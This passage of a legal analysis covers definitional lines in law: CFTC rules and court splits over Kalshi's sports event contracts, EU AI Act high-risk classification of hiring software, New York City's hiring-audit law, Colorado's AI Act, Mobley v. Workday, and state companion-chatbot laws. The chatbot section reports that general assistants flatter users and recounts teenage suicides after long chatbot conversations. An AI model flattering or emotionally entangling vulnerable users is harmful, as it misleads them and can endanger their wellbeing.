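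Nelson replied that the special rule gives the CFTC no more authority to displace state gambling laws than to displace state laws on terrorism or assassination, which are on the same list. That is a fair point about gambling in general, but it doesn't explain which contracts the word "gaming" was supposed to cover. Nevada has a better answer in the rule's history, because the CFTC wrote in 2011 that Congress had wanted to "prevent gambling through the futures markets". It would be odd if a power to keep gambling off the exchanges let them offer it in states that ban it.

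Nelson's second ground was that Rule 40.11 banned gaming contracts, so Kalshi had broken federal rules by listing them. But the rule applies only to contracts based on an "excluded commodity", a category that includes certain events with an economic consequence. Nelson held elsewhere in his opinion that a sports result isn't an excluded commodity, because it lacks that consequence. The two grounds therefore work only as alternatives. The rule banned the contracts if they have the required consequence, and otherwise they weren't swaps.

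Both sides also cite other federal laws. A 2006 act on internet gambling excludes trades on licensed exchanges from its definition of a bet, which suggests that Congress saw exchange trading as different from betting. Nelson answered that the act was not meant to change other gambling laws. The CFTC notes that the legal definition of a commodity explicitly excludes onions and movie box-office receipts, and argues that courts shouldn't add more exceptions. That supports a broad reading of "commodity", but the exceptions don't help a court decide what counts as an event.

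### The CFTC's rules of 2026

While the courts disagreed, the CFTC rewrote its rules to favor the exchanges. In February 2026 it withdrew a 2024 proposal that would have confirmed the outright ban and defined gaming to include election contracts. CFTC chairman Michael Selig called the proposal a "frolic into merit regulation", meaning the agency would have judged whether contracts were worth having.

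The agency's replacement, proposed on June 10, adopted the 2024 court's reading of "involve", which the agency had fought. It defined gaming as any activity that has rules, is typically done for recreation or to entertain others, and has measurable results that depend on the participants' "luck, skill, or athletic ability". DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming* notes that this definition covers both roulette and football. It does not cover elections or film awards.

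This definition covers every mixture of skill and chance, as Pennsylvania's 2017 definition of a slot machine does, but it isn't a ban like Pennsylvania's. The CFTC would weigh a list of factors to decide which gaming contracts are acceptable. A reasonable potential for hedging or pricing would count strongly in a contract's favor, but a contract without either could still pass if its price gave people useful information. For example, hotels and restaurants might use the price to plan around a team's chances.

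The CFTC proposed to disfavor contracts on games of random chance because trading in them produces no useful information. Nobody can improve on the known odds of a fair roulette wheel, but traders who study football can make better forecasts. In New York's fantasy sports case, judges disagreed about whether skill at prediction makes a contest something other than gambling. The CFTC accepts that sports contracts involve gaming and treats their predictability as a reason to allow them.

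The CFTC approved the final rule on December 4, 2026. Contracts involving gaming are no longer banned as a class. A letter from Kalshi's lawyer William Havemann, quoted by Sieroty, sets out how the rule sorts sports contracts:

- Contracts on the "aggregated outcomes" of professional or college events are unlikely to be contrary to the public interest, especially if they settle on objective criteria and the exchange monitors trading and cooperates with the leagues.
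- Contracts on injuries, referees' decisions, fights, events below college level, or "discrete actions involving specific participants" are contrary to the public interest.

The rule also prohibits contracts on casino games of chance, such as slot machines and table games. It takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register.

The distinction between aggregated outcomes and discrete actions is a proxy for how easily someone could cheat. One pitcher can throw a bad pitch on purpose, but fixing a whole game is usually harder. A contract on whether a receiver will score at least one touchdown is a boundary case because it looks like a contract on a player's total for the game, but a single catch can settle it. An exchange that wants to sell bets on discrete actions has a reason to describe them as totals.

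### A line drawn by license

In October the CFTC also addressed the problem of the unlawful sportsbook with two rules (Tupikova, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*, 2026). The first, effective October 19, excludes licensed sportsbooks and casinos from the definition of a swap (Tupikova, *CFTC Swap Carve-Out for Licensed Sportsbooks Takes Effect*, 2026). The second, still a proposal, would write event contracts on sports, politics and culture into the definition (Law360, *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*).

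These rules would put the two Raiders wagers in different legal categories because different kinds of business sell them. This protects sportsbooks from the consequences of Kalshi's reading, and it is easy to apply, since anyone can check whether a business has a license. But close substitutes would get different treatment, which Weisbach warned against in tax law. A betting company could choose its regulator by choosing which license to use, and customers in a state that bans sports betting could still place the same wager through an exchange. An exclusion for licensed businesses also would not cover Roth's ping-pong players, who have no license.

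The Ninth Circuit remarked that Congress listed some counterparties whose contracts aren't swaps, including the Federal Reserve banks, and left sportsbooks off the list. The CFTC has since in effect added sportsbooks, so a court may have to decide whether the agency had the power to do that.

### How much weight the CFTC's definitions carry

Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, courts no longer have to defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so Nelson did not defer to the CFTC's views on what counts as gaming. The CFTC, which supported Kalshi in the case, suggested that the court could decide what a swap is.

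Nelson cited *Loper Bright* even when he rejected the agency's reading of its own Rule 40.11. *Loper Bright* concerned statutes, and courts still sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations, but only where the regulation is genuinely ambiguous. Nelson thought the words "shall not list" were clear.

The special rule seems to give the CFTC the kind of express authority that *Loper Bright* still allows, because under it the agency "may determine" which contracts are contrary to the public interest. The Dodd-Frank Act also required the CFTC and the securities regulator to define "swap" further by rule. The October rules would have the best chance of being upheld if courts treat them as an exercise of that power to define the term. Even then, judges must decide how far the power extends, and Nelson thought Congress would have to speak clearly before a financial agency could take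 over the regulation of sports betting from the states.

*Loper Bright* also allows judges to find an agency's view persuasive, particularly if it has been consistent, but the CFTC reversed its positions between 2023 and 2026 on the meaning of "involve", the economic purpose test and whether the special rule allows outright bans. In 2026 it also argued in court that sports contracts don't involve gaming while proposing a rule under which they do.

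The final rule weakens only part of the Ninth Circuit's decision. Havemann argued in a letter that the final rule makes the court's reading of Rule 40.11 "moot", and the court had said its reading would hold only until the agency amended Rule 40.11. But Nelson's first ground, that the contracts probably aren't swaps, doesn't depend on that rule. Lee's position is less certain because he postponed the special rule question, reasoning that Rule 40.11 still barred gaming contracts.

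### Where the courts stand

The appeals rulings so far concern temporary orders, so the judges have only estimated who will probably win. Kalshi had a lighter burden in the Third Circuit, where it won, because that court required only a "reasonable chance of success", while the Ninth Circuit asked whether Kalshi was likely to succeed. Still, the two courts interpreted the same sentence of the statute in incompatible ways.

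| Appeals court | State | Trial court sided with | Position on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | New Jersey | Kalshi | For Kalshi, April 2026 |
| Fourth | Maryland | Maryland | Undecided in late August 2026 |
| Sixth | Ohio, Tennessee | Ohio; Kalshi in Tennessee | Unresolved in September 2026 |
| Ninth | Nevada | Kalshi, then Nevada | For Nevada, August 2026 |
| Tenth | Utah | Utah | For Utah, September 2026 |

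The Utah ruling means the state can enforce its gambling laws against Kalshi. Evans's *Tenth Circuit Backs Utah in New Blow to Kalshi's Sports Prediction Markets* reports that the ruling upheld a trial court's refusal to block enforcement, so it too may leave the final question open. Evans describes the Sixth Circuit both as having rejected Kalshi's argument and as still considering it, which could both be true if the court had ruled only on an interim request. A Michigan state court has ordered Kalshi to block local customers from its sports contracts, with penalties of up to $500,000 a day.

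Federal trial courts elsewhere are also split. One in Arizona ruled for Kalshi in May, and one in New York ruled against it in July. The Ninth Circuit sent the question of whether Kalshi's election contracts are swaps back to the Nevada trial court, which hadn't yet considered it. Kalshi may do better on those contracts, because an election affects taxes and spending more directly than a football game does.

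Native American tribes have their own claim, since federal law gives them a role in regulating gambling on their land. In September the Ninth Circuit held that two California tribes were likely to succeed in arguing that Kalshi's sports contracts on tribal land violate the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act. Rybaltowski (2026) writes in *Issuance of CFTC final rules on event contracts sets the stage* that tribal gaming businesses see the dispute as a threat to their existence and have allied with a coalition of states.

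New Jersey asked the Supreme Court on September 2 to review the Third Circuit's decision. Kalshi plans its own petition against the Nevada ruling. In December, it cited the CFTC's final rule as a reason for the Ninth Circuit to delay putting that ruling into effect.

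## AI defined by intended purpose: the EU high-risk list and New York City's hiring-tool law

Much of the EU AI Act classifies an AI system by what its seller says it is for, whereas the CFTC's October rules classify a football wager by which license its seller holds. The Act puts its heavier duties on systems meant for sensitive purposes, such as grading students, scoring borrowers and choosing whom to hire. Hiring software is a good test of this approach because New York City, Colorado and a federal court in California have had to draw similar boundaries.

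### What counts as an AI system

A product has to be an AI system before its purpose matters. Article 3(1) of the Act describes a machine-based system with some autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Ordinary software also runs on machines and produces outputs, so the definition depends on the word "infers" to distinguish AI from other software. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models.

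The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explained how it reads the definition in *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). It left out four kinds of software:

- systems that improve or speed up established mathematical methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods";
- basic data processing, such as a database filter that finds everyone who bought a product last month;
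- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that evaluates positions by rules people wrote;
- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

The first exclusion could matter for hiring. A logistic regression multiplies each fact about an applicant, such as years of experience, by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The weights can come from a company's past hiring decisions, and if its managers favored men, the formula probably will too. According to the Act's preamble, hiring software may repeat old patterns of discrimination.

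It is unclear whether the exclusion covers such a formula, or only technical uses like the Commission's examples of weather simulation and satellite networks. The Commission also counts spam filters that learn from labeled emails as AI, and engineers have long built such filters with logistic regression. A vendor of a simple scoring tool could cite the exclusion to argue that the tool isn't AI, and a regulator could cite the spam filter example to argue that it is.

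The fourth exclusion covers systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Read literally, it excludes a large neural network that predicts no better than an average from the definition of AI. The Commission warned against applying the definition mechanically. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

### Intended purpose

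The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, such as some medical devices. It also treats a system as high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas that include education, employment and policing. The employment entries cover software for recruiting, selecting and managing workers. These uses are legal, but they bring duties such as assessing risks and providing for human oversight.

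Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documents. The provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. It classifies the system before putting it on the market, when there may be no record of how anyone uses it. The economic purpose test for futures also relied on a forecast of use, but an exchange had to satisfy a regulator before trading began. An AI provider assesses its own system, and a regulator may check the assessment later.

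The EU again relied on the provider's intention when it amended the Act in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Features for convenience or better performance don't count.

Providers can exploit a category that depends on their own descriptions. The Commission tried to limit this in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the draft, a vendor can't avoid the high-risk category by writing "not for hiring" in its terms of service if its advertisements show recruiters ranking applicants. Requiring a person to approve each decision doesn't avoid it either, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for.

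The Commission goes further with systems that have many uses, such as general chatbots. If a provider presents its system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's text, which separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose. The Commission's position is easier to defend as an interpretation of sales materials, since a company that advertises an assistant for every office task has arguably included hiring. But a provider can then avoid the high-risk category by clearly excluding hiring in every document, without changing the software.

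### The Article 6(3) exceptions

Some software on the Annex III list does only clerical work. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt such a system if it meets any one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews or checking a lawyer's bar membership against the official register.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has finished, for instance by polishing the text of a written assessment without changing its conclusion.
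3. It detects patterns in past decisions, such as inconsistent hiring, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
4. It prepares for an assessment, for instance by converting files or sorting degrees into standard categories.

The provider doesn't have to show separately that the system is safe. But the European Commission wants these conditions read narrowly, in light of the Act's requirement that the system not materially influence the decision. Sorting documents by type can qualify as procedural, but labeling them "useful" or "less useful" can't. Software isn't preparatory if it recommends an outcome in a particular case.

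A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how well they will work. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling. The Commission gives the example of a tool that flags unusual hiring decisions, which could qualify under the third condition unless it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

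A provider that uses an exception must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments kept the registration requirement but reduced the information the provider has to submit. National regulators can ask for those reasons, order the provider to comply with the full rules, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid them.

### One CV sorter in three versions

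Suppose a company builds software that reads a CV, picks out the person's jobs, degrees and skills, and compares them with a job advertisement. It could sell the software in three versions.

| Version | Buyer | What it does | Class under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Employer | Puts the extracted facts into a database that recruiters can search | Listed but exempt; the provider must document and register it |
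| Ranking | Employer | Scores each applicant and shows the top five | High-risk |
| Coaching | Applicant | Suggests changes to the CV that would improve the applicant's chances | Not listed, so no registration |

The ranking version doesn't qualify for an exception because its scores shape the decision, and it probably also counts as profiling. The coaching version might make the same comparison, but the Commission puts it outside the list because the applicant controls it and the employer never sees the results.

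The line between filing and ranking is less clear. Suppose a recruiter wants people with five years of experience who know the programming language Python. There are at least three ways to find them:

- Applicants enter these facts in a form, and an ordinary database filters them. This is basic data processing, so it isn't AI.
- An AI system extracts the facts from CVs, and the recruiter searches the resulting database. This is the exempt filing version.
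- The recruiter gives the criteria to an AI tool, which searches CVs and online profiles and produces a shortlist. The Commission gives this as an example of a high-risk system.

All three might produce the same forty names. The Commission can say that in the third case the software decides who matches. But in the second case the software also excludes an applicant if it misses the word "Python" in a badly formatted CV.

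A vendor might also try to split the ranking version into two products, one that extracts facts and one that sorts people. The Commission would assess them together if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. This test is harder to apply when different companies make the two products, because the first company may not know how the second uses its output.

The law firm McCann FitzGerald already uses the draft to advise employers. Its *Employment Spotlight* says a system is probably outside the rules, or eligible for an exception, if its function is purely logistical, informational or retrospective and doesn't shape outcomes. A vendor that removes its scoring feature to meet this description may have done what the legislature wanted. The change is strategic redesign only if the product still does much the same job, for instance because recruiters now sort search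 results by the number of matching keywords.

### When a customer changes the purpose

A customer can also use a product in a way its maker didn't intend. An employer could buy the coaching version and use it to rank applicants, interviewing those whose CVs get the fewest suggested changes. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

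The employer would be badly placed to carry out a provider's duties, because it would need to document and test software that it didn't build and may not be able to inspect. It might not realize that it had become a provider.

The documents a general chatbot's maker publishes affect who has the legal duties. If they consistently rule out hiring, an employer that uses the chatbot to rank applicants has changed its purpose and takes on the duties. If they don't, the Commission would consider the chatbot high-risk from the start, so its maker should already have complied. Regulators can read the documents, but they will rarely see a manager pasting CVs into a chatbot. Laws on companion chatbots also have to deal with users who ignore the declared purpose.

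The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. They will have to explain when a customer's use amounts to a change of purpose.

### Later dates and unfinished guidelines

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The rules for Annex III systems, including hiring software, were due to start on August 2, 2026, and those for safety components a year later. Amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review, delayed the Annex III rules to December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives August 2, 2028 as the new date for safety components. The EU said it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

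The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk systems on May 19, 2026, and asked for comments. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*. Like the guidelines on the definition of AI, these guidelines won't be binding.

The delay gives vendors another way to stay outside the rules, because Article 111 exempts systems already on the market when the rules start, until their design changes significantly. A vendor could therefore launch a ranking tool in November 2027 and keep selling it without complying, as long as the tool's design does not change significantly. Software for public authorities has to comply by August 2030 even if its design has not changed.

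### New York's weighting rule

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, defines hiring tools by their role in a decision. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor check it each year for race and gender bias, and must publish the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group. If software advances 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women, the ratio for women is 21/30 = 0.7. Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but the law sets no minimum.

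The technical definition in New York City's Local Law 144 is broad. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), it starts with any computational process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics". A logistic regression plainly fits, whether or not it counts as AI in Europe. The main limit is that the tool must "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion.

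The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined the vague term "substantially" more precisely in an implementing rule. According to FairNow's *What Is the NYC AI Hiring Law?*, the rule covers software only if its output is the only criterion, the most significant criterion, or a means of overriding a human decision. A score that a recruiter takes seriously but weighs less than the interview falls outside the rule, even though it might "substantially assist" the decision in the ordinary sense.

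This resembles the predominant factor test for gambling, and it has the same problem of measurement. Suppose an employer gives each applicant a final mark that is 40 percent software score and 60 percent interview score. The interview looks more significant. But suppose the software's scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 20 points, while interviewers give nearly everyone similar marks, with a standard deviation of 5. If the two are unrelated, the variance of the final mark is

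(0.4 × 20)² + (0.6 × 5)² = 64 + 9 = 73.

The software accounts for 64/73, or about 88 percent, of the differences between applicants. The employer needs an audit if "most significant" refers to the effect on who gets hired, but not if it refers to the weights.

The employer can choose the weights and can probably change them in a few minutes. It has reason to do so, both to avoid the auditor's fee and because publishing a low impact ratio could attract lawsuits. The EU approach avoids this gap because, under the Commission's draft, software that evaluates applicants is high-risk if it appreciably influences the decision, even if other criteria count for more.

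### Why 18 audits out of 391 proves little

Researchers at Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the institute Data & Society wanted to know whether New York City's hiring-tool law was useful to job seekers, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

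The researchers warned that the absence of an audit doesn't show a violation. An employer that doesn't use a covered tool doesn't have to publish anything, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. The findings therefore don't establish that about 95 percent of employers were breaking the law.

The share of employers that post an audit is the product of three unknown quantities: the share that use scoring software, the share of those whose use is covered, and the share of those that comply. These invented figures all give 18 employers out of 391:

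| Situation | Use scoring software | Of those, covered | Of those, post an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most employers avoid the rule | 80% | 6% | 96% |
| Most employers break the rule | 80% | 60% | 9.6% |
| Few employers use the software | 5% | 95% | 97% |

The city would need a broader definition in the first row's case and more inspectors in the second. In the third, the law might be working well.

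At least five employers posted an audit but no notice that the students could find. Those employers had presumably accepted that the law covered them, so the missing notices may be partial non-compliance, but five employers are too few to say much about the other 373.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its hiring-tool law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies (AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*).

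This is good evidence that the department missed violations, but it doesn't give a violation rate, because the 17 are only potential violations and one company could account for several. According to the Comptroller's press release, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, the department struggled most when employers disclosed no AI use and posted no audit. Such an employer may have no hiring software, may have arranged its hiring to stay outside the rule, or may be ignoring the law. To find out which, inspectors would have to ask what software it uses and how much weight it gives the scores.

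The EU database could solve part of this problem, because a provider that claims an Article 6(3) exception has to say so publicly, and regulators can then compare the claim with the product. But a provider that decides its system isn't on the Annex III list doesn't have to register it, so that decision is as hard to see as a New York employer's decision that the city's law doesn't cover its tool.

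### Colorado's substantial factor

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The phrase resembles New York City's, but Colorado defined it much more broadly. A factor was substantial if it came from an AI system, assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. Even a score given little weight could meet this test, because it can alter the outcome for an applicant near the cutoff.

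Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 30, 2026, and a federal lawsuit challenged it. The state's attorney general then said he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On May 14 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government.

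Colorado's new law applies to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The National Law Review explains that this means playing a meaningful role in the decision. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

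To compare the wordings, suppose a recruiter weights a software score at 20 percent, an interview at 50 percent and references at 30 percent.

| Law | Trigger | Does it cover the score? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | System meant for evaluating candidates | Yes |
| New York City statute | "Substantially assist or replace" | Arguable |
| New York City rule | Only or most significant criterion, or an override | Probably not |
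| Colorado, 2024 | Capable of altering the outcome | Yes |
| Colorado, 2026 | "Materially influence" | Probably |

Colorado's revision of its AI law changed what companies must do more than which systems the law covers. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies no longer have to run risk programs, assess impacts or take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. They mainly have to tell people when they use a covered system, give them information after an unfavorable decision and respect some limited rights. These lighter duties give companies less reason to avoid being covered, but they also do less to prevent discrimination.

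### Is a software vendor the employer's agent?

Older anti-discrimination laws prohibit discriminatory hiring by any means, without defining AI. Casey and Lemley recommend this approach. These laws still have to define who is responsible, which is the main dispute in *Mobley v. Workday*.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), he was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Federal employment discrimination law covers employers, including their agents, and employment agencies. Workday was not the company that would have hired Mobley, so he had to show that it was either an employer's agent or an employment agency.

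In July 2024 the court decided that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But it could plausibly be an agent, because its customers had allegedly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)). On this reasoning, what the software does matters more than how the vendor describes it. An employer that filters applicants in a spreadsheet has not delegated that job to the spreadsheet's maker.

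Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the ruling partly to the court's wish to avoid loopholes in liability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, supported the agent theory. But after *Loper Bright* the court owes the Commission's reading no deference, so the theory depends on the meaning of the word "agent" itself.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claims against Workday to proceed on behalf of a group that may include millions of applicants (Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025)). According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age law doesn't protect applicants from practices that merely have a worse effect on older people, as two appeals courts elsewhere have held.

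In June 2026 the court let more claims proceed, including one that the software uses proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment (Freeman Mathis & Gary). Workday had also argued that it couldn't be liable under California law if its customers weren't. The court disagreed, because an agent can be directly liable under that law for its own discrimination (Duane Morris).

These rulings do not decide whether Workday's software discriminated, or finally settle whether Workday is an agent. If it is, other vendors could try to avoid that status by selling software that only applies criteria the employer has chosen, as the filing version of the CV sorter does. The employers would then be making the decisions, and someone in Mobley's position would have to sue each of them separately.

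## Companion chatbots: declared purpose against actual use

Employers can use a general chatbot to rank job applicants, and teenagers can treat it as a best friend. The EU's high-risk list starts from the intended purpose the provider declares. American states that regulate companion chatbots have mostly chosen other criteria, partly because people get attached to products that nobody sells as companions.

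Some companies sell companionship openly. Replika and Character.AI users chat with personas that can act as friends, mentors or romantic partners. Companies market general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini for work, study and much else, but some people confide in them in the same way.

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require providers to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Most add protections for minors. The laws differ a good deal in which chatbots they cover.

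### What makes a chatbot a companion

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines companion chatbots by what they can do, regardless of what the provider intends. It covers an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several conversations.

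New York's 2025 law defines AI companions by their design. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025), an AI companion is a system "designed to simulate" a sustained human-like relationship by doing all three of the following: remembering earlier conversations to personalize later ones, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal life.

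Oregon's 2026 law has nearly the same definition. *The Rest of the West*, published by the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, calls Oregon's definition behavior-based because a system must actually do these things. But the definition also contains the words "designed to simulate", so a provider could argue that it never designed the relationships its users build for themselves.

Requiring all three behaviors makes both laws easy to avoid. A company could fall outside both definitions by stopping its romantic characters from asking unprompted emotional questions, even if it kept the characters and their memories. Lawyers once avoided the corporate tax similarly, by adjusting one factor at a time.

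Washington's 2026 law resembles California's but leaves out the phrase "social needs", which Gluck (2026) suggests in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* may widen California's scope. Whether it does depends on the word "including" in California's definition. If "including" introduces examples, California's law may cover a chatbot that comforts a lonely user once and then forgets the conversation. If it introduces requirements, "social needs" is an extra condition and California's definition is narrower than Washington's.

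Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", as Tobey and colleagues report, and don't require a relationship. A second New York law, which the governor signed on October 28, 2026, is about as broad. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to any generative AI system with a natural language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses". It calls these systems "covered AI companions", although the definition also fits a chatbot that explains tax forms.

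### Exclusions

Because the definitions are broad, much depends on the exclusions:

- **California** excludes bots "used only for" customer service, business operations, productivity, research or technical help. It also excludes simple voice-activated speakers, and video game bots that can't discuss anything but the game.
- **New York's 2025 law** excludes customer service bots, systems that a business uses internally, and any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance.
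- **Oregon** excludes game bots, voice devices, and software that operates solely for listed purposes such as customer service, education, patient care or productivity.
- **Washington** excludes game bots, voice devices and narrow teaching tools. Business and productivity bots lose their exclusion if they sustain a relationship and tend to stir the user's emotions.
- **New York's 2026 law** excludes systems that a business uses internally. Customer service and productivity bots qualify only if they are "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose".

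Only New York's 2025 exclusion refers to marketing, and a provider might meet that condition by describing a general assistant as a research tool. New York's 2026 law requires the provider to restrict the product itself. This is hard to do because a customer service bot built on a large language model will often answer a question about football if the customer persists.

California defines companion chatbots by what they can do, but its main exclusion depends on how they are used. If one employee starts confiding in a productivity bot, the bot is arguably no longer "used only for" productivity. The statute doesn't specify whether the business's use or the employee's counts.

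### Three products

Three products can serve as examples. A character app offers personas that remember users and ask how they feel. A general assistant remembers past chats, and some users treat it as a friend. In a fantasy video game, generative AI writes an innkeeper's lines, but the innkeeper talks only about the game.

| Law | Coverage turns on | Character app | General assistant | Innkeeper |
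|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Capability | Yes | Probably | No |
| New York, 2025 | Design, with three behaviors | Yes | Arguable | Probably not |
| Oregon | Design, with three behaviors | Yes | Arguable | No |
| Washington | Capability | Yes | Probably | No |
| Colorado and four others | Simulated conversation | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| New York, 2026 | Ongoing, adaptive responses | Yes | Yes | Yes |

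The innkeeper falls outside New York's 2025 law because it doesn't discuss the player's personal life. The 2026 law has no such requirement and no exception for games. It lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators must withhold from anyone they haven't verified as an adult. One is any output suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character that is human, is alive or has emotions. Read literally, the law forbids the innkeeper from telling a child that it is tired. A scripted innkeeper could still say so, because a script isn't generative AI. As with Skee-Ball in Pennsylvania, a definition broad enough to prevent avoidance also covers something that probably worried nobody.

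General assistants are the boundary case, and California's legislative staff changed their emphasis on them within a year while the definition stayed the same. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis written before the law passed, contrasted general models such as ChatGPT with platforms "explicitly marketed as companion chatbots". The same committee's *SB 1119* (2026) stated that ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots" because they use emotional language, recall earlier chats and flatter their users. TechNet, an industry group, had read the definition this way from the start. In its opposition letter, quoted in Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* (2025), it called the definition overbroad because it included general-purpose models.

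The governor signed the 2026 bill, known as Adam's Law, on September 10. It requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. From July 2027, operators that admit children must also assess risks before release and undergo independent audits. Legislators named this companion chatbot law after Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, a general assistant.

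Adam's Law keeps the 2025 definition. Eichen and Leong (2026, *Adam's Law*) conclude that this definition probably covers some general chatbots, provided they can recall past interactions and meet a user's social needs when prompted. On this reading, an assistant without memory might not be covered. But the law requires operators to turn memory off by default for children, so a child's account would lack one of the features that make the product a companion. The law presumably still applies, because the system can remember once somebody changes the setting.

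### How common companionship is

California's legislators had only rough figures on how many people use general assistants as companions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users in which only a small subset did so. Those users reported more loneliness and less social contact, though lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. In 2026 the committee's staff, citing a report by Minnesota's attorney general, added that roughly half of teenagers report using companion chatbots, 24 percent at least weekly and 11 percent daily. The staff didn't separate character apps from general assistants.

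A small share of a general assistant's users can be a lot of people. Character.AI has more than 20 million users. An assistant with 800 million users would have 20 million companion users if 2.5 percent of them treated it as a friend.

### Product or speech

Lawsuits over chatbots have mostly addressed a different question, whether a chatbot is a product or a form of speech. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after developing a romantic relationship with a Character.AI persona. In the wrongful death case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 the judge rejected this defense and let the case proceed on a product liability theory. The parties have since settled, so there was no final ruling on either point.

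If a chatbot is legally a product, a plaintiff can argue that its design was defective, whether or not it counts as a companion. Laws that restrict what a chatbot may tell children become much harder to defend if its output is the company's protected speech.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection drew on a 2024 Supreme Court opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as an AI system acts more independently of human choices. Committee staff argued that a language model's sentences don't express anybody's message because the company can't foresee them. They acknowledged a counterargument from the legal scholar Eugene Volokh and co-authors that people who carefully shape a model's answers to reflect their own views may be speaking through it. Volokh and co-authors expected any boundary based on the amount of human involvement,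 which is another continuum, to require murky, case-by-case judgments.

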